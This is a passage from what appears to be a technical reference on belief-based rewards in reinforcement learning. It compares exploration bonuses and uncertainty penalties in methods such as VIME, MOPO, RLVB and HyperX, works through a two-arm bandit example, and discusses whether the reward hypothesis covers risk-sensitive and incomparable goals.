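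| VIME | Transitions | Divergence of the new belief from the old | Bonus | No, it learns from bonuses it has already received | In theory, but rescaling can keep it high |
| MOPO | Transitions | Estimated error of the model | Penalty on the task reward | No | No, because no new data arrive |
| Believed-state reward | The state of the world | Usually the expected task reward | Whole objective | Yes | No |
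| RLVB | A hidden answer | How likely a teacher with the exact posterior would be to choose the action | Whole objective during training | The teacher does | No |

A reward based on beliefs about the environment's rules can be an addition to a task or the whole objective. The variance bonus and VIME use it as an addition. *Active Learning of MDP Models*, by Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, makes learning the rules the whole objective, for cases where nobody has defined a task reward yet. It derives its belief-based rewards from three measures of how well the agent has learned the transitions.

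### Open and covered pulls

A bonus for uncertainty can make one agent explore and another avoid learning, and a penalty can have the opposite effect on each. The example below, which was calculated for this reference and is not a published result, shows both effects.

An agent has ten pulls to divide between two arms. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays either 0 on every pull or 1 on every pull, with equal probability, so the standard deviation σ of the agent's belief about B's payment is 0.5. The agent can make each pull open or covered. It sees the payment from an open pull immediately. A covered pull pays the same amount, but the agent doesn't see the payment until all ten pulls are over.

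The designer can add a bonus of βσ or a penalty of λσ each time the agent pulls an arm, where σ describes the agent's belief about that arm just before the pull. Pulling arm A never brings a bonus or penalty, because its σ is zero. A *fixed-belief* agent plans as if it will learn nothing more, like the agent with the variance bonus. A *foresighted* agent takes account of every belief it might later hold, like a Bayes-optimal agent. The table gives their average task reward over the ten pulls, assuming the fixed-belief agent's pulls are open.

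| Extra reward | Fixed-belief agent | Foresighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a bonus with β below 0.2 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Bonus with β between 0.2 and 0.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Bonus with β above 0.6 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Penalty with λ below 3.4 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Penalty with λ above 3.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Without a bonus, the fixed-belief agent compares 0.5 for B with 0.6 for A and always pulls A. With a bonus, B looks worth 0.5 + 0.5β, which exceeds 0.6 when β is above 0.2. After one open pull reveals B's reward, the agent can use the better arm, which is worth 0.8 per pull on average. Its expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7.

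The foresighted agent makes that open pull without any bonus. But if β is above 0.6, a covered pull of B is worth 0.5 + 0.5β, more than the 0.8 it could earn by knowing B's reward, so it keeps all its pulls covered. Its task reward falls to 5.0, less than it would earn by ignoring B.

A penalty makes B look even worse to the fixed-belief agent, which therefore never tries it. The foresighted agent expects 6.0 from staying with A and 7.7 − 0.5λ from one open pull of B, so it pulls B if λ is below 3.4. At β = λ = 1, the bonus makes only the fixed-belief agent learn, while under the penalty only the foresighted agent learns.

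This happens because σ is concave in the belief. If p is the probability that B gives a reward of 1, then σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. An open pull leaves the average of p at 0.5 but reduces σ to zero. For the foresighted agent, learning therefore removes a bonus of 0.5β, or a penalty of 0.5λ, from every later pull of B. The fixed-belief agent ignores this change, so it treats the bonus as a permanent increase in B's reward and the penalty as a permanent decrease.

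The fixed-belief agent is also indifferent between open and covered pulls, because its plan never uses what it might learn. If it chose between them with equal probability, it would average 7.4, and if all its pulls were covered, it would get only 5.0. The variance bonus works as a reward for exploration because in most environments the agent sees the results of its actions whether or not it plans to use them.

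It also matters whether a penalty applies to uncertain actions or to being uncertain. Suppose the agent loses λσ on every pull until it knows B's reward, even when it pulls A. The penalty no longer affects the fixed-belief agent's choice, because it is the same for both arms. But the foresighted agent would lose 5λ over ten pulls without learning B's reward, and only 0.5λ if it pulled B first, so even a very large penalty encourages it to explore. A reward for certainty in a ρPOMDP works this way. MOPO instead penalises uncertain actions and plans with a fixed model, which makes its agent cautious.

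### Correcting the agent's estimates

Bonuses and penalties can both help an agent that misjudges the value of its actions. Lidayan and colleagues write the agent's total loss, compared with a Bayes-optimal agent, as the sum of its losses at each step:

$$\text{regret}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(V^*(h_t)-Q^*(h_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here hₜ is the history so far, V* is the highest expected task reward from that point, and Q* is the expected task reward if the agent takes action aₜ and then acts optimally. In the two-arm example, the fixed-belief agent without a bonus loses 7.7 − 6.0 = 1.7. Each pull of A with at least three pulls left loses 0.2, because it delays the pull that would reveal B's reward. A pull of A with two left loses 0.1, and the last pull loses nothing. Eight losses of 0.2 and one of 0.1 add up to 1.7.

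A bonus reduces this loss if it changes the agent's choice in the right situations, even if it doesn't equal the value of the information. For the fixed-belief agent, any β above 0.2 is equally good. But the variance bonus doesn't depend on how many pulls are left. If the agent had only one pull in total, the same bonus would make it lose 0.1, because it could never use what it learned.

Lidayan and colleagues classify penalties for surprise as corrections for the opposite mistake, overestimating the value of risky states. Such a penalty helps where unpredictable places are often dangerous. In a safe environment, it can lead an agent to sit in front of a blank wall, where it can predict everything it sees.

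Exploration and caution can go together. In RLVB, the agent chooses between gathering more evidence and answering, so a more cautious agent also explores more. Sin and colleagues call an answer premature if the exact posterior for the most likely answer is below 95%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, one model with a belief line, the share of premature answers on HiddenGames fell from 95.1% before training to 34.5% after, while evidence-gathering steps rose from 3.6 to 8.3 per episode.

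An agent can take more steps without exploring better. On Pro-Worlds, which the model had not trained on, training raised the average number of steps from 9.8 to 31.7, but 90.4% of the model's answers were still premature. A teacher with the exact posterior solved every game, taking 14.7 steps on average.

### Belief-based rewards and the reward hypothesis

An agent computes its belief from its history, so a belief-based reward assigns a number to each step of any history. The agent can maximise the expected total of these numbers as it would any other reward. This fits the *reward hypothesis*, associated with Richard Sutton, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

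Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when the hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions on histories. An agent might prefer a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another to the certainty of a third. Four conditions come from the theory of expected utility by von Neumann and Morgenstern:

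- *Completeness*: for any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility u(h) over histories h. A reward then always exists, because the designer can reward a step t after history h with the increase in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). Computing this reward may require remembering the entire history.

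A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest step. It requires a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, which says how adding a step to the start of two histories affects the preference between them. If γ is 1, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories it adds the step to. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five conditions hold if and only if the utility has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

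where t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h, and the discount γ(t) can vary from step to step.

Expected totals of belief-based rewards satisfy the first four conditions because each history has one total. But they usually violate the fifth if a step consists only of an observation and an action. Suppose the treasure hunter earns 1 − H(b) after each reading from a sensor that is 80% accurate. A first reading earns 0.28 whether it is "left" or "right", so by the formula the two readings should also be worth the same after an earlier "left". But two readings of "left" earn 0.96 in total, while "left" followed by "right" earns 0.28.

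The reward becomes Markov if the designer includes the belief in the state, as in a belief MDP. Adding memory to the state similarly solves a problem in an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). An environment has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only the two policies that take a different action in each state. No Markov reward makes only these policies optimal. If both were optimal, both actions would be optimal in each state, so a policy that took the same action in both states would be optimal too. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct one if it can.

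A reward on hyper-states need not be the expected value of a reward on world states. Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe more than the agent does. If the designer sees the true states and has preferences over them that meet all five conditions, an ordinary reward r(s, a) can express those preferences. An agent that can't see the state then maximises the average of this reward under its belief, and that average is linear in the belief. A reward that is nonlinear in the belief therefore expresses a preference about what the agent knows, although adding actions for making reports can turn a convex one into an ordinary reward. Rewards for observations are simpler, and Thomas and colleagues note that a designer can easily rewrite them as rewards on states, for instance by storing the latest observation in the state.

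These results describe what an agent would do if it maximised its reward, which the agent with the variance bonus does not do. At β = 1, the fixed-belief agent in the two-arm example earns 7.7 from the task and 0.5 in bonus, for a total of 8.2. The foresighted agent earns 5 from the task and 5 in bonus, for a total of 10. The fixed-belief agent does better at the task because it fails to plan for the highest total.

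### Goals that no single reward can express

Some forms of caution don't fit the hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept that the five conditions accurately describe what a Markov reward requires, but question whether every goal should meet them. They point out that the independence condition excludes risk-sensitive goals.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal of this type, in which an agent maximises its expected total reward minus c times the variance of that total. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1, which is better if c is above 2. The agent has to remember the first reward to do this, so Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the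 fifth condition and suggest adding that reward to the state.

That produces the right policy in this example, but such preferences also violate independence. With c = 3, an agent prefers a guaranteed payment of 1.1 to a guaranteed payment of 1. If each payment instead has a 50% chance of being replaced by zero, the larger payment scores −0.36 and the smaller one −0.25, so the preference reverses. Giving the agent more memory doesn't help, because the score depends on histories that might have happened as well as the one that did.

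MOPO's penalty, by contrast, depends on uncertainty about the model at each step, so every history still has a fixed total. Luis and colleagues' objective adds or subtracts the standard deviation of the agent's belief about its total reward, so it is not an expected total. Cohen and Hutter's worst case is not an expected total either. Suppose there are two models, and action X gives a reward of 1 under the first and 0 under the second, while action Y gives the reverse. Each action has a worst case of 0, but a coin flip between them has an expected reward of 0.5 under both models, so the coin flip has a better worst case. An agent that maximises one expected reward can never do better by flipping a coin than by taking the better of two actions.

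*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) gives the example of an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose that foraging nearby brings 5 units of food with a 10% risk, foraging further away brings 10 units with a 30% risk, and the limit is 20%. The animal should forage nearby. But if there is a 50% chance that bad weather will keep it safely at home, the risks fall to 5% and 15%, both within the limit, so it should plan to go further. Adding the same chance of staying home to both options reverses its preference. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal.

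When the weather is certain to be good, the animal does best by flipping a coin between the two trips, which brings 7.5 units of food on average at a risk of exactly 20%. A fixed penalty can't reliably produce this behaviour. At 0.25 units per percentage point of risk, both trips are worth 2.5 after the penalty, so the animal has no reason to choose either one or any particular mixture. At any other penalty, it always prefers one of the trips. A designer who tries to limit average uncertainty by adjusting MOPO's λ could face the same problem.

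It is unclear whether real animals have such goals. The reversal occurs because the limit applies to the average risk. If an animal simply dies when its temperature gets too high, a reward that stops at death can describe this without violating independence. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that several drives can often be combined into one number, but argue that the limits on physiological variables make this difficult. They also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons encode different kinds of prediction error. This is relevant to how brains learn, but it doesn't show that an animal's preferences violate one of the five conditions.

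Completeness can also be disputed. Abel and colleagues mention values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Hamidi and Deacon add an example from evolution, arguing that no single scale ranks organisms in different ecological niches. This argument is weaker when applied to individual agents, because an organism doesn't have to choose what kind of organism to be.

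The objection matters more in practice for rewards on knowledge. If a robot can learn either where a person is or how a machine works, an entropy reward values one bit about each equally. A designer with no view on how to compare them still has to choose weights to create a single reward. Abel and colleagues suggest considering other ways to describe goals, including constraints and logical statements.

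### What protects the task reward

The reward hypothesis concerns whether some reward can express a goal. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will still achieve that goal after a designer adds a bonus to the reward. The seven formulations differ in what prevents the bonus from outweighing the original reward.

The variance bonus fades as the agent learns. In the two-arm example, it disappears after one open pull, and the agent then chooses by task reward alone. The bonus fades only if observations are informative, so with covered pulls it would never fade. VIME's bonus should also fade, unless the model is wrong or rescaling keeps the bonus high.

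In HyperX, Zintgraf and colleagues anneal the bonuses. This corrects the objective, but the agent still has to unlearn habits it acquired while the bonuses were high and find the new best policy. In the two-arm example, a foresighted agent trained with β = 1 would have learned to keep its pulls covered. Once β fell below 0.6, it would have to discover that open pulls had become better.

A potential-based bonus of any size leaves a foresighted agent's best policy unchanged. In the two-arm example, the designer could set the potential to −βσ, using arm B's σ whichever arm the agent pulls, and to zero after the last pull. Every policy would then receive a total bonus of 0.5β, so the foresighted agent would still make an open pull and earn 7.7.

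The fixed-belief agent gets no help from this bonus. It expects its belief to stay the same, so it predicts the same bonus for both arms, γΦ(b) − Φ(b), where Φ is the potential, and continues to pull A. A potential that depends only on the belief can therefore help agents that learn from the bonuses they receive, as in the experiments by Lidayan and colleagues, but not agents that plan with a fixed belief. None of the seven formulations in the table has this protection in the form its designers normally use.

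The other four have no mechanism that removes or cancels the belief-based part of the reward. Araya-López and colleagues make knowledge the objective in a ρPOMDP, so there may be no separate task reward to protect. MOPO keeps its penalty because the penalty is meant to change which policy is best. The believed-state reward needs no such mechanism because it is the expected task reward.

RLVB replaces the outcome reward, but its teacher answered 97.5% of HiddenGames and all of Pro-Worlds correctly, so an agent that copied it perfectly would do very well at these tasks. The best trained models reached 48.5% on HiddenGames and 32.4% on Pro-Worlds, so their errors are more likely to come from misreading the evidence and imperfect learning than from a conflict between the reward and the task.
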